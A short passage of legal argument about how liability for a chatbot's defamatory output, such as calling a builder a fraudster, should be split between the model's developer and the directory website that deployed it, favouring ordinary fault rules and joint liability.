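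Sometimes the developer should bear most or all of the loss. This is so if it hid test results that showed the model inventing convictions, or promised that the model would decline to discuss private individuals. It is also so if the developer wrote the instructions and ran the chatbot itself, while the directory only added a chat box to its website. If the directory ran every check it owed, it wasn't negligent and has no share of the fault. Ordinary fault rules already produce these results, without a special rule that developers always pay.

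A rule that only the developer is liable could also leave the builder worse off. He knows he was called a fraudster on the directory's website, but he may not know whose model the directory uses, and the developer may be on another continent. If the two companies are jointly liable, he can collect from the directory, which can then pursue the developer.
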